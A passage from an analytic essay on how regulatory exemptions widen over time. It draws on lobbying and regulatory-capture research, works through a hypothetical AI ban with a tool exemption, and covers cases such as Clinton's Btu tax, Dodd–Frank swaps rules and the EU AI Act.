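Exemptions did not save President Clinton's 1993 energy tax, which would have taxed fuels by their heat content, measured in British thermal units (Btu). By April his administration had exempted many of the industries that had lobbied hardest, and the Los Angeles Times' *Lobbyists Win Changes in Energy Tax Proposal* (1993) reported that the burden would shift towards consumers. *Power Politics Now Shaping Energy Tax*, in Oil & Gas Journal, a trade paper hostile to the tax, predicted that exemptions would set industries and regions against one another. The coalition argument depends on this kind of division. The House of Representatives passed the tax by six votes, but Oil & Gas Journal's *Energy Taxes Still a Threat in the US* reported that wavering members had supported it only after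 being promised that the Senate would change it. The Senate replaced it with a petrol tax of 4.3 cents a gallon.

The exemptions probably failed to win support because the administration asked for so little in exchange. *The Btu tax is dead, long live the Btu tax* reports that almost every lawmaker or lobbyist who sought an exemption got one without giving up much, until it was doubtful whether the tax would raise much money. The exemptions also undercut Clinton's claim that all Americans would sacrifice equally, as Time's *I Hear You, I Hear You* observed. An unpopular energy tax might have failed anyway, so the case doesn't refute the coalition argument. It does suggest that sponsors need to make exemptions conditional on support, and stop granting them before the rule is no longer worth passing.

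Exemptions can also divide a rule's supporters. Polk and Schmutzler give the example of environmental groups in two regions. Both groups want less global pollution, but each would like the other region to bear the cost. The groups may then work to shift the burden instead of defending the rule.

### Unequal lobbies and repeated play

Proposition 2 assumes that the lobbies are alike, but real industries seldom are. In the linear example, if the first industry has a θ of 3 because it is well connected and the second has a θ of 1.9, the first seeks a loophole and pays a tax of 5, while the second lobbies generally and pays 8.5. If the first industry causes nine tenths of the pollution, the average tax on pollution is 5.35, lower than the 6 that two industries lobbying together would have obtained. Two equal industries with a θ of 3 would have paid 7.5. Exempting the industry that causes most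 of the harm is therefore a poor way to get a strict rule, even if it weakens the opposition.

The model is also played once, whereas firms lobby year after year. Lobbies that expect to meet again may hold together, because either can punish a defection by defecting next time. Bombardini and Trebbi cite a model by the economist Pecorino in which this kind of threat sustains joint lobbying for tariffs. In the linear example with equal industries, a lobby that breaks ranks saves θ − 2 in the first round. If the other then seeks loopholes for ever after, the defector pays 4.5 − θ more in every later round. Let δ be the weight it puts on each round relative to the one before. It keeps to the common fight if

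δ ≥ (θ − 2) / 2.5.

At θ = 2.1, even very short-sighted lobbies would stay together, because a weight of 0.04 is enough. At θ = 4 they need a weight of 0.8. Repetition therefore restores the common front most easily just above θ = 2, where the gain in strictness is greatest in the one-round model. But the punishment works only if each lobby notices what the other does, and Polk and Schmutzler expect loophole lobbying to be the more secretive kind.

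The effect of loophole lobbying also changes when firms can keep lobbying after a rule has passed. If repeal is out of reach, firms have little reason to lobby against the whole rule, so loophole lobbying no longer diverts effort from that fight, and only its direct effect of widening exemptions remains. A legislature that offered exemptions to pass a rule would benefit from divided opposition once but face requests for wider exemptions every year.

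### Will exempt firms defend the line?

Firms that are already exempt might resist some of those requests. An exemption is worth more to a firm if its competitors don't have it, and in the linear example a rival's loophole lobbying directly lowers the firm's payoff by 0.5. A company that sells contract-drafting software under the tool exemption has good reason to keep a frontier developer with a better product out of the same category. Exempt firms that acted on this would slow creep, and they would know the definition better than any advocacy group.

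But keeping others out is also a shared good. Suppose that twenty software firms are exempt, that excluding the frontier developer is worth $2 million to each, and that a campaign to do it would cost $5 million. No firm would pay for the campaign alone, though together they would gain $40 million. Each would, however, pay $500,000 for a ruling worth $2 million that its own next product counts as a tool. Polk and Schmutzler's reasoning therefore applies among exempt firms too, and it predicts that they will neglect to defend the exemption's boundary and will each try to widen it for their own products. The exception is an exemption with one or two holders, each with enough at stake to pay for the defence. A ruling for one firm's product may also let in rivals, since a regulator who accepts a stronger contract drafter from one company will find it hard to refuse another's.

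In a dispute over the Dodd–Frank banking law of 2010, the lobbying seems to have been aimed more at widening an exemption than at defending it. The law regulated swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a fuel price. It exempted "end users", ordinary businesses that use swaps to hedge against price changes, but expressly excluded banks from the exemption. The Fiscal Times' *Business Groups Seek Swaps Exemption* (2011) quotes Michael Greenberger, a former official at the agency that regulates such contracts, complaining that the end users "won't take yes for an answer". Regulators had repeatedly told them that they would not have to post collateral, yet they kept lobbying. Greenberger thought that the big banks were using the campaign to get themselves exempted, by describing their own trades as hedging. He had long warned about unregulated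 derivatives, so his account of the banks' motives is a critic's. Still, the exempt firms could easily have stressed how they differed from the banks, and he doesn't describe them doing so.

Firms outside an exemption may also respond by demanding one of their own. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. BTU Tax Plan Revised; Industry Wary of Results* reports that during the fight over the Btu tax, a gas industry representative complained that the administration had exempted ethanol and methanol used in vehicles but had made no corresponding exemption for natural gas. He could have asked the administration to tax all three fuels alike, but an exemption for gas would also have put them on equal terms and saved his industry money.

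## Why would officials agree to widen an exemption?

A firm can lobby for a wider exemption, but someone in government has to grant it. In Peltzman's model, an official weighs the votes he gains against the votes he loses, but many decisions about exemptions fall to agency staff who never stand for election. Suppose that, under the AI ban with its tool exemption, a developer asks the regulator to accept that its system is under human direction because an employee reads the system's log every evening. The official may agree because the developer is right, but theorists of regulatory capture have described several other reasons why she might.

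### Future employers and familiar people

Officials often leave for the firms they used to regulate, and people from those firms often join the agencies. This "revolving door" gives an official a personal stake in her rulings, even if nobody offers her anything. Suppose she earns $120,000 a year and the developer's compliance department pays $400,000. If she expects a helpful ruling to raise her chance of a job there by 5 percentage points, the ruling is worth $14,000 a year to her on average, while the public doesn't know who she is and won't reward her for refusing. An exemption ruling also suits this kind of exchange better than a general relaxation of the ban, because one firm benefits and knows which official helped it.

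Yet career prospects can also make officials strict. Firms hire former officials largely for their knowledge of the rules, and an official shows that knowledge when she catches a firm breaking them. She may also gain from a complicated exemption, since firms near its edge will pay someone who can interpret it, but a complicated exemption need not be wide. There is little evidence on which effect is larger in agency decisions. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) wrote that scholars had yet to account for insiders' expertise in administrative policymaking, although most lobbying takes place there.

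An official who never wants to leave the agency can still come to see things as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture in his work on financial regulators' behavior before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to, or meet socially. The official in the example may have studied with the developer's engineers and may want them to think her competent. When they tell her that reading the log in the evening is normal professional practice, she believes them more readily than she would believe a campaigner.

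A law that bars former officials from industry jobs for two years would weaken the motive of future employment but would not affect cultural capture. Cultural capture is also much harder to detect, because an official who has absorbed the industry's outlook will sincerely give the same reasons for a ruling as one who has weighed the evidence and found the industry right.

### Facts that only the firm has

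To decide whether an evening reader is enough, the official needs to know how often the system does something harmful before anyone opens the log. The developer has that information and she doesn't. Regulators value such information highly. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in which respondents said they valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The developer can benefit from this without lying, by choosing which tests to run and which results to send. Because of free riding, the public doesn't pay for contrary evidence, so the official's file may contain only tests that the developer chose.

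A firm can also influence officials by supplying too much information. Under American law, an agency that proposes a rule must normally invite written comments and consider them before issuing a final version, and a court may later review whether it did. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) argued that well-resourced participants can exploit this duty by submitting so much technical material that they gain control over the decision, which she called "information capture". If the developer sends 40,000 pages, an official reading 50 pages an hour needs 20 working weeks to get through them. A small advocacy group can't keep up, so it stops contributing. The official can't safely ignore any of the material, because a point she overlooks may become grounds for a lawsuit. The simplest way to avoid a suit from the developer is to grant what it asks.

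Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in public comments to American agencies on AI. They gathered the responses to 40 federal requests for comment, discarded short, duplicate and mass-produced ones, and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, but cited less than every other kind of commenter except private individuals. At equal length, a comment from a university or a civil society organisation contained more than twice as many citations as one from a business, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone offer little support for information capture.

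That conclusion holds only for a narrow version of the idea. Wagner worried about volume, and a comparison at equal length removes differences in volume. Tran and colleagues also left out reports and other supplementary material attached to comments, where much of the bulk would be. A firm that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing and still give the official information that nobody else can check. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how the citations affected regulators. They do show that, at least in open proceedings on AI, other groups can and do bring outside research to an agency.

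### What politicians gain

Agency staff answer to politicians, who set their budgets and can call them to account. A legislator rarely has time to follow a dispute about the definition of a tool, so lobbyists, as Hall and Miler describe, "subsidise" the intervention of particular legislators by doing part of the work needed to challenge the agency. Because intervening still takes effort, a legislator who does so also warns the agency that ignoring him might bring an investigation. The official in the example may then agree to the evening reader because a member of the oversight committee has sent a letter, even if she has no interest in a job and no sympathy for the developer.

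Stigler thought of politicians as selling favours to industries. The legal scholar Fred McChesney added that politicians can earn support by threatening an industry and then relenting. He called this rent extraction, using the economists' term "rent" for income above what a competitive market would allow. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation*, he noted that groups have reason to organise to avoid losses as well as to obtain gains. Sidak, in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, a review of McChesney's 1997 book, describes rent extraction as officials taking a portion of wealth while refraining from expropriating all of it.

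Used cars are a standard illustration of McChesney's argument. A 1982 US Federal Trade Commission rule would have made dealers disclose defects and warranty terms. According to the Independent Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, the dealers spent millions seeking relief from Congress, which vetoed the rule later that year. In the institute's view, the dealers lost because they paid only to keep the status quo. But the same events fit Stigler's account equally well. Showing extraction would require evidence that legislators wanted the threat so that they could collect money for lifting it, and here the threat came from the commission, not from Congress.

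If legislators do gain from relenting, they have a reason to prefer exemptions that expire. Firms that win a permanent exemption have less reason to keep supporting the legislators who granted it. If the exemption lapses every two years, the firms must win it five times in ten years, and their support arrives before each election, when legislators need it. A legislator about to retire might rather grant a permanent exemption in return for more support at once. But firms would offer less than the full value of a permanent exemption, because a later legislature could repeal it.

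This reasoning explains why an exemption might last longer than anyone intended, but it explains less well why one might widen. A legislator who benefits from repeated renewals wants the exemption to be valuable and insecure, and has little reason to want it wide. Renewal does give firms outside the exemption a regular chance to ask to be included, and each firm added is another supporter at the next renewal. But a temporary exemption ends unless somebody acts, so its opponents only need to block a bill, while opponents of a permanent exemption have to pass one. An expiry date may therefore slow widening when opponents are organised, but encourage it otherwise.

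### Moral arguments as cover

Officials and legislators have to defend their decisions in public, and higher earnings for four companies are a poor justification for widening an exemption. Voters who don't know about an exemption may later learn of it from a journalist or a rival candidate, so a careful legislator considers how they would react. Firms also risk a public backlash. Amazon cancelled a planned second headquarters in New York after an outcry over the $3 billion in public subsidies it had secured.

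In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked for the Federal Trade Commission, offered an explanation of how commercial groups get round this difficulty. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (Dudley 2018) recounts his parable. Laws in the American South once banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists openly supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly supported it because it removed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please the bootleggers while making the Baptists' moral argument. The two groups did not have to cooperate or even like each other. Yandle later added that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than about its principle. They would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, because they wanted to reduce competition without reducing consumption.

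Yandle was explaining support for restrictions, whereas here a firm wants an exemption from one. If the restriction exists for safety, its defenders already have a moral argument, so the firm has to find Baptists of its own, such as patients, disabled people or soldiers. In the AI example, a patients' group might campaign for systems that detect tumours, and a developer might support the campaign while making sure the amendment exempts any system "used in medical research". A general model licensed to a single hospital might then qualify. The patients' argument is good, but it justifies only part of what the amendment permits. Comparing the amendment with the argument made for it is probably the simplest way for an outsider to notice that someone else helped to draft it.

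Commercial and moral groups can also join forces against an exemption. Dudley describes how the EPA decided not to list used oil as a hazardous waste, because its analysis suggested that listing would discourage recycling. The Hazardous Waste Treatment Council, which represented waste treatment companies, sued together with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The American Petroleum Institute joined in, presumably because recycled oil competed with its members' products. In 1988 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the agency.

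To Dudley, the treatment companies were seeking rents, and the rules they helped to obtain were stricter than a cost-benefit comparison would support. Wansley (2015) argues in *Virtuous Capture* that such groups can be useful. When a powerful industry blocks a justified rule, he says, legislators should strengthen firms that would profit from the rule, for instance by subsidising clean energy companies that will later lobby for a carbon tax. He thinks an established industry might fail to stop this because its managers think in the short term and because a subsidy for other firms is easier to pass than a tax on the industry itself. This suggests that a legislature could slow the widening of exemptions by creating businesses that profit from strict rules, such as licensed testers of AI systems, provided it accepts that the testers will ask for more testing than is useful.

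McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, tested Yandle's theory statistically. They reasoned that moral cover is easier to find for "social" regulation, which concerns health, safety and the environment, than for "economic" regulation, which concerns matters such as prices and market entry. Political spending should therefore have more effect on social regulation. For 29 American industries from 1998 to 2012, they compared each industry's accumulated lobbying expenditure and campaign contributions with the number of federal restrictions likely to apply to it. They estimated that likelihood with a computer analysis of each agency's regulations. As predicted, social regulation responded more strongly to political spending.

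The test has limits, some of which McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge. Lobbying may follow regulation instead of causing it, because an industry that expects new rules will spend money to resist them. The study had no instrument (an outside factor that affects regulation only through lobbying) to separate the two directions. It also classified regulations by agency, so everything from the Federal Election Commission counted as economic. A more basic problem for exemptions is that the study measures the quantity of restrictions. It can show that industries with more political activity face more social regulation, but not that moral arguments help firms escape it.

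### What comments and meetings change

Studies of American rulemaking are more directly relevant to decisions about exemptions. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that comments from businesses influenced the content of final rules but comments from others did not. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of commenters, which fits the view that officials give way most easily when nobody argues the other side.

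Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups and found that attention from Congress constrained the groups' influence, but attention from the president did not. This suggests that a legislator's interest can protect a rule as well as threaten it, perhaps because a group finds it harder to win a quiet concession when several legislators with different constituents are watching.

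Later work suggests that comments achieve less. A study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge such comments to protect themselves in court while keeping to their own policy. If he is right, the flood of paper Wagner describes may take up officials' time without changing their minds.

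Groups also lobby agencies less visibly, before a proposal exists. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, argues that this lobbying can shape what an agency proposes and keep subjects off its agenda. An exemption added at this stage would already be in the first published draft, so it would not show up as a change made in response to comments. Firms can also go to the White House after the comment period has closed. The Office of Management and Budget reviews the most important rules before agencies publish them, and it will meet anyone who asks. In *Psst, wanna change the law?*, a newspaper blog post, Haeder and Yackee report that hundreds of groups lobbied this office over the regulations that carried out President Obama's health care law.

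Haeder and Yackee (2015) also measured how such lobbying is associated with changes to rules. *Influence and the Administrative Process* examined the 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups had lobbied on only 126 of them. Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text that each agency sent to the office with the text it finally published. The median lobbied rule in their analysis changed by 11 percent. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 points more.

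Haeder and Yackee found no statistically reliable effect of meetings attended only by public interest groups, and concluded that industry had an influence that these groups lacked. But the estimated effect of these meetings was about 5 points, twice that of industry meetings, and so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero. The data therefore don't show that the office treats the two kinds of meeting differently. Haeder and Yackee also measured how much a rule changed, not whether it became looser or stricter, and they claim only an association, not a cause.

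One of their examples concerns an exemption in American rules on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which covered certain essential uses, including some asthma medicines. When the Food and Drug Administration prepared to end the exemption for several medicines, pharmaceutical groups lobbied the White House office. One group gave it a document asking for a later end date for a widely used asthma drug, and the final rule gave that drug an extra year. No public interest group had lobbied on the rule.

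### When does agreement amount to capture?

The asthma drug case has the usual marks of capture: an industry asked, nobody opposed it, and the exemption lasted longer. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss would want more evidence. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which they edited, defines capture as the repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. In his chapter on detecting capture, Carpenter asks anyone who alleges it to say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute, and to show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended this and pushed hard enough to have plausibly caused it. As Tran and colleagues note, Carpenter does not accept a match between a rule and one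 group's preferences as sufficient evidence.

The asthma case may meet the test of intent, since a group asked for the delay in writing, but it does not establish harm to the public interest. If patients needed another year to change to a different medicine, and the extra damage to the ozone layer was small, the delay was good policy and the company's profit was incidental. A critic would have to show that patients could have switched in time. Haeder and Yackee treat the case as only suggestive.

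It is hard to see how to judge an interest group's influence without a standard of the public interest, though using one may seem to bring politics into what should be a factual question. Wansley cites the legal scholar Einer Elhauge, who argued that nobody can call such influence excessive without some view of what the right outcome would have been. Someone who thinks the ban on AI systems is too strict will see a wider exemption as a correction, whoever asked for it.

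Carpenter's standard is so demanding that it misses some real cases. It fits cultural capture badly, because engineers who share an official's assumptions can influence the official without intending to. The standard also does little to show how serious a case is. Carpenter and Moss therefore distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation or with a wholly different one, from weak capture, where the regulation still helps but less than it should. Most exemption creep would be weak capture at worst. A ban that has come to exempt 40 percent of dangerous systems still stops the other 60 percent, so repealing it would make things worse.

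With the evening reader, the developer has asked for the ruling, so the case against it depends on whether an evening reader catches dangerous actions in time. If the developer's tests show that he does and independent testers get the same result, the official has been persuaded by evidence and a critic has no case. If nobody outside the company can run the tests, neither a critic nor the official can show whether the ruling harmed the public. The official could reduce the doubt by granting the exemption only if independent testers get access, and a developer confident in its results should have little objection.

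## How does an exemption widen one step at a time?

A firm can keep making requests whether its earlier ones succeeded or failed. Much American lobbying takes place after a law has passed, while officials are putting it into effect, which political scientists call ex post lobbying. Hye Young You (2014), in *Three Essays on Lobbying*, examined 633,731 US lobbying reports from 1998 to 2012 and found that almost half of the lobbying on specific bills came after Congress had finished voting on them.

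### Lobbying after the vote

The finding rests on roughly 75,000 reports that named at least one of 174 important or controversial bills that began in the House of Representatives and became law between 2001 and 2010. Each report gives only the period in which the lobbying happened, so the order is unclear when the final vote fell in the same period. Among the cases with clear dates, 43.6 percent of the lobbying came after the vote. Counting the unclear cases as lobbying before the vote lowers the share to 37.3 percent. Among the clear cases, the share rose from 17 percent for the Congress of 2001–2002 to 49 percent for the Congress of 2009–2010.

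The explanation that You offers is that a law often settles only part of who gains what and leaves the rest to agencies. The Dodd–Frank Act ran to some 2,300 pages and still required regulators to write 398 further rules. In her model an industry gains Π in total from a law, and firm j receives

βαⱼΠ + (1 − β)PⱼΠ − its lobbying costs.

Here β is the fraction of the gain that all firms share as soon as the law passes, αⱼ is the firm's market share, and Pⱼ is the fraction of the rest that it wins, which depends on its size and on how hard it lobbies afterwards. Suppose a law is worth $100 million to an industry and β is 0.4. A firm with 10% of the market gets $4 million without lobbying. If it lobbies after the vote alongside firms with another 40% of the market, and all of them lobby equally hard, it also gets a fifth of the remaining $60 million, or $12 million. Lobbying before the vote would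 only have increased the total, and most of the increase would have gone to other firms.

Smaller firms therefore have good reason to let the largest ones pay for the fight over the bill and to spend their own money later. Lobbying on Dodd–Frank fits this fairly well. Small and medium firms filed 51 percent of their lobbying reports after the vote, compared with 40 percent for large firms. Trade associations, which should concentrate on the bill itself under the model, filed 42 percent afterwards, close to the share for large firms. But the large firms in the data filed 2,543 reports in total and the smaller ones 221, so large firms still filed about nine times as many reports after the vote.

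Firms that lobby at this stage often compete with each other. Two big derivatives exchanges, CME Group and IntercontinentalExchange, strongly opposed Dodd–Frank, but once it had passed, they fought each other over the details of a plan to limit traders' positions.

The share was lower for the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. Cezar (2024), in the working paper *Politics beyond institutional design*, reports that 30 percent of the lobbying on it came after it had cleared Congress. Across several American trade agreements, Cezar found that longer and more binding implementing rules were associated with more lobbying mainly among the organisations that spent most. Membership organisations were less active at that stage, as Olson would have expected.

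Lobbying reports do not record what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it, so these figures cannot show how often firms sought exemptions. Some of the later lobbying may also concern the next law on the same subject, as when a lobbyist names last year's budget act but has next year's in mind. Hye Young You checked for this and also found heavy lobbying after the vote on laws that Congress does not renew each year. The data therefore show that many firms are still lobbying when officials decide what a law's terms mean, and that the contest over an exemption can continue long after the public debate has ended.

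### Why a step is easier than the whole

A legislature that would reject a very wide exemption may still reach one in stages. The law professor Eugene Volokh explains how in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He uses the term "slippery slope" for cases where one decision makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a second decision that some supporters of the first would oppose. Most of his examples concern guns, free speech and privacy, but several of his mechanisms apply directly to exemptions.

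One of them works through resemblance. For example, a legislature of 100 members might be considering whether to exempt hospitals from the AI ban, and perhaps drug companies as well. The table divides the members in the proportions Volokh uses in an example about school vouchers.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Neither | Hospitals only | Both |
| 20 | Neither | Both | Hospitals only |
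| 20 | Hospitals only | Neither | Both |
| 10 | Hospitals only | Both | Neither |
| 10 | Both | Neither | Hospitals only |
| 30 | Both | Hospitals only | Neither |

A proposal to exempt both hospitals and drug companies gets 50 votes and fails. A proposal to exempt only hospitals gets 60 and passes. A year later the drug companies ask for the same exemption, and that proposal also gets 60 votes, because 20 members who wanted no exemptions think it unfair to exempt hospitals but not drug companies. The 20 members who wanted to exempt only hospitals end up with the outcome they liked least, which could not have happened without their votes for the hospital exemption.

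Volokh thinks something like this happened in the Netherlands. Dutch courts began by declining to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die. They then extended this to patients who were suffering unbearably but were not terminally ill, and later to patients whose suffering was mental. In a 1994 case the court reasoned that it mattered whether the suffering was irreversible, not where it came from. Each new group resembled the previous one in the way the judges had treated as decisive.

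Arguing that two cases are alike fails when the people deciding care about a difference between them, or when few of them mind unequal treatment. When Volokh wrote, American courts allowed some limits on speech, such as those on defamation and obscenity, but had refused to allow limits on racist speech by analogy. The drug companies would have got 45 votes if only 5 of the 20 members who wanted both or neither had cared about equal treatment.

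Small steps also escape notice. A voter might spend an hour reading about a change that would cost him $50 a year but not about one that would cost him $5, so ten $5 changes could pass without him reading about any of them. Journalists also prefer a new story to the sixth or seventh instalment of an old one. Voters who do hear of a small change often defer to the experts or institutions they usually trust, and anyone who fights it risks looking like an extremist.

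But deference can just as easily help a small change that narrows an exemption, if respected institutions support it. Opponents can also learn to resist small changes on principle. Volokh notes that where people oppose every tax increase, however small, winning one fight to raise a tax from 20 to 40 percent may be easier than winning ten fights over 2 points each. On a subject that already has the public's attention, such as abortion, five small changes may attract more coverage than one large one.

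Firms meanwhile make investments that depend on the exemption. The economists Coate and Morris, whom You cites, argue that people who have acted to benefit from a policy become willing to pay more to keep it. If a regulator narrows the tool exemption before a company builds a product to fit it, the company loses an opportunity. If the regulator narrows it after the company has spent $50 million on the product, the company loses that money too, and it can truthfully say that it relied on the rules. Reliance better explains why exemptions seldom shrink than why they grow. It matters little when firms don't build on the exemption because they expect it to lapse, or when they could sell the product under the full rule with few changes.

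An exemption can also create the interest group that asks for the next one. Volokh imagines a Congress that legalises the sale of marijuana but keeps a ban on advertising it. The newly legal multi-billion-dollar industry, with employees, customers and friendly legislators from the states that grow the crop, can then lobby against the ban. On Olson's reasoning, a firm lobbies on its own only if its expected gain exceeds the cost, so a firm that was too small for lobbying to be worthwhile may hire lobbyists once it has grown tenfold.

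Exempt firms will not ask for a wider exemption as they grow if they see no profit in one. Marijuana sellers, for example, might not seek permission to advertise if they think advertising would only move customers from one brand to another. A larger exempt sector is also easier to notice and may attract opponents who had ignored it.

Legislators rarely know how many votes a movement can deliver, so they also treat its last victory as evidence that it is strong. This evidence can change quickly. In 1991, after the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, the bill's supporters announced that the gun lobby had lost its hold on Congress. That October the House voted 247 to 177 against banning 13 models of assault weapon, and the gun lobby announced that it had recovered.

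These mechanisms are possible, but it is hard to show that they have operated in a particular case. Volokh chose not to build his article on case studies because it is generally very difficult to tell whether an earlier legal change caused a later one or the later one would have happened anyway. He claims only that one step can raise the probability of the next. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, also stress that one argument can make the next more likely without making it highly likely.

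Someone who takes the risk seriously might oppose every exemption from the start, but this would also block useful ones. If the exemption for hospitals would save lives and legislators reject it only because they fear what might follow, patients lose something that most legislators wanted them to have. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (Enoch 2001) argues that people should perhaps not use such arguments at all. The arguments assume that people are bad at keeping to distinctions, which implies that people will also be bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones. That seems too pessimistic for exemptions, since a legislator can at least ask which mechanism is supposed to operate and whether its conditions hold.

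### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Repeated requests can eventually succeed even if no step makes the next one easier. Suppose developers ask for a slightly wider tool exemption every three months for five years, and each of the twenty requests has a 10 percent chance of approval. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent.

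This sounds like a proof that exemptions must widen, but it counts only one side's attempts. Let someone also try to narrow the exemption in each round, with a 5 percent chance of success, and let every success move the boundary by one step. Over n rounds the expected net movement is

n × (w − r),

where w is the chance that an attempt to widen succeeds and r the chance that an attempt to narrow does. With these figures it is 20 × (0.10 − 0.05), or one step. The chance that the exemption ends up wider than it began is about 61 percent, and there is a 17 percent chance that it ends up narrower. If both kinds of attempt succeeded 10 percent of the time, the expected movement would be zero, although the chance of at least one widening would still be 88 percent. So creep depends on the gap between the two rates, and one successful request proves little.

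The mechanisms that Volokh describes matter because they can change the gap between w and r. Resemblance and growth raise w, and reliance lowers r. If each success added 5 percentage points to the chance of every later request, the expected number of successes in twenty rounds would rise from 2 to about 3.3, and the net movement from 1 step to 2.3. A success can also be followed by lower chances, because firms may bring their best cases first. If each success took 5 points off the later chances, the expected number of successes would fall from 2 to about 1.3, and the exemption would hardly move.

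Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose a single official decides all twenty requests, never changes her mind, and has a 10 percent chance of being sympathetic. The developers then have a 10 percent chance of twenty successes and a 90 percent chance of none. The expected number of successes is still 2, but the chance of at least one is 10 percent, compared with 88 percent if the attempts were independent. A firm that she has refused would do better to wait for her successor or ask someone else than to ask her again. Cezar describes interest groups that take "two bites at the apple" by pressing the same demand in different places. A law that lets several agencies interpret an exemption gives firms more attempts that are close to independent.

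The steps can also differ in size. An accident might lead the legislature to undo ten years of small concessions in one vote. Firms gain most from repeated requests when no such reversal happens and when people who want a narrower exemption push for it much less often than those who want a wider one, as the free-rider problem suggests they will.

### When the conduct moves and the text does not

When a firm redesigns its products to fit an exemption, it may be engaging in what legal scholars call avoision, which is conduct that obeys the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the concept to the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and counts a firm's behaviour as avoision only if it also makes economic sense. The paper cites estimates that bringing a single system into line with the act can cost as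 much as €400,000, while the heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of a firm's worldwide revenue. Together, these costs give firms a strong motive to escape the act without breaking it.

Yew and colleagues sort the possible moves into three tiers by how much of the law still applies afterwards. In the first tier, a firm places its activity outside the law's scope and has no duties under it. In the second, the firm stays within scope but claims an exemption from some or all duties. In the third, it accepts regulation but arranges to fall into a category with lighter duties, as a car maker does when it designs a passenger vehicle to count as a light truck.

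Yew and colleagues' example for scope comes from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutation-causing chemicals to create crops with similar qualities, which the rules did not cover. This defeated the rules' purpose if legislators were worried about what altered plants might do to health or the environment, but not if they were worried about the technique of inserting genes. Yew and colleagues say only that the practice "perhaps" ran against the regulation's intent. The same doubt will arise whenever a law names a technique without stating the harm it is meant to prevent.

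Their main example of an exemption is the one for research. The AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company might call a product research while earning money from it, much as Japan hunted whales under a scientific exemption. The label does not always work. Several defendants in US patent cases have tried and failed to bring profitable activities within the exemption for experimental use. Patent holders lose money when a rival's research exemption is too wide, so they have a reason to sue, and a court then has to decide what counts as an experiment. A safety rule protects the public in general, and often nobody has enough at stake to sue.

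A firm could exploit the tool exemption in the invented AI ban in a similar way. The AI Act's definition of an AI system refers to machines that operate with some autonomy. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm might try to avoid this definition by adding a "human veneer", a person who formally makes the decision after the system has given its advice. They argue that this may not reduce the danger, because people tend to rely too much on such advice. The employee who reads the log in the evening could be a veneer or a real safeguard, and the exemption's wording would not distinguish between the two.

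No one knows how common such behaviour is. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoision of the AI Act had been documented when they wrote, and they support their predictions mostly with cases from other fields.

Avoision can make later requests easier. If ten firms already sell systems with a token approval button, an eleventh can cite them as precedents, and a regulator who wants to forbid the button must disrupt ten businesses that relied on her silence. An official interpretation that accepts the button, or an amendment that writes it into the law, then looks like a small change to existing practice.

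Avoision can also lead to a stricter law. Volokh describes how people who want one can present the next restriction as merely closing a loophole, which attracts voters who dislike seeing a law evaded and makes the change seem too minor for others to resist. California's first ban on assault weapons proved ineffective, and the state later adopted a broader one, justifying it as closing a loophole. In the arithmetic of repeated attempts, visible avoision raises r, so a firm that wants to keep its loophole has a reason to use it quietly.

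## Which past exemptions have widened, and who gained?

Four exemptions have records long enough to trace from their original purpose to their later use: the relief from Germany's charge for renewable power, the American exemption for food ingredients that experts consider safe, the light-truck category in American fuel-economy rules, and the whaling convention's permits for scientific research. These cases show who gained and whether the exemption widened through amendment, a moved threshold, a looser reading of the rule or redesign by firms. They can't show how often exemptions widen, since they are well known partly because they did.

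### Germany's relief from the renewables surcharge

For about two decades, German electricity users paid for the growth of wind and solar power through a surcharge on each kilowatt-hour. Legislators worried that it would drive heavy industry abroad, so from 2003 they let the firms that used the most electricity pay a reduced rate. (The surcharge was separate from the energy tax that Anger and colleagues studied.)

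At first a firm had to use 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year to qualify. Legislators lowered this threshold to 10 GWh in 2004, and to 1 GWh for relief starting in 2013. They also lowered the minimum ratio of a firm's electricity costs to its value added, from 20 percent to 15 and then 14.

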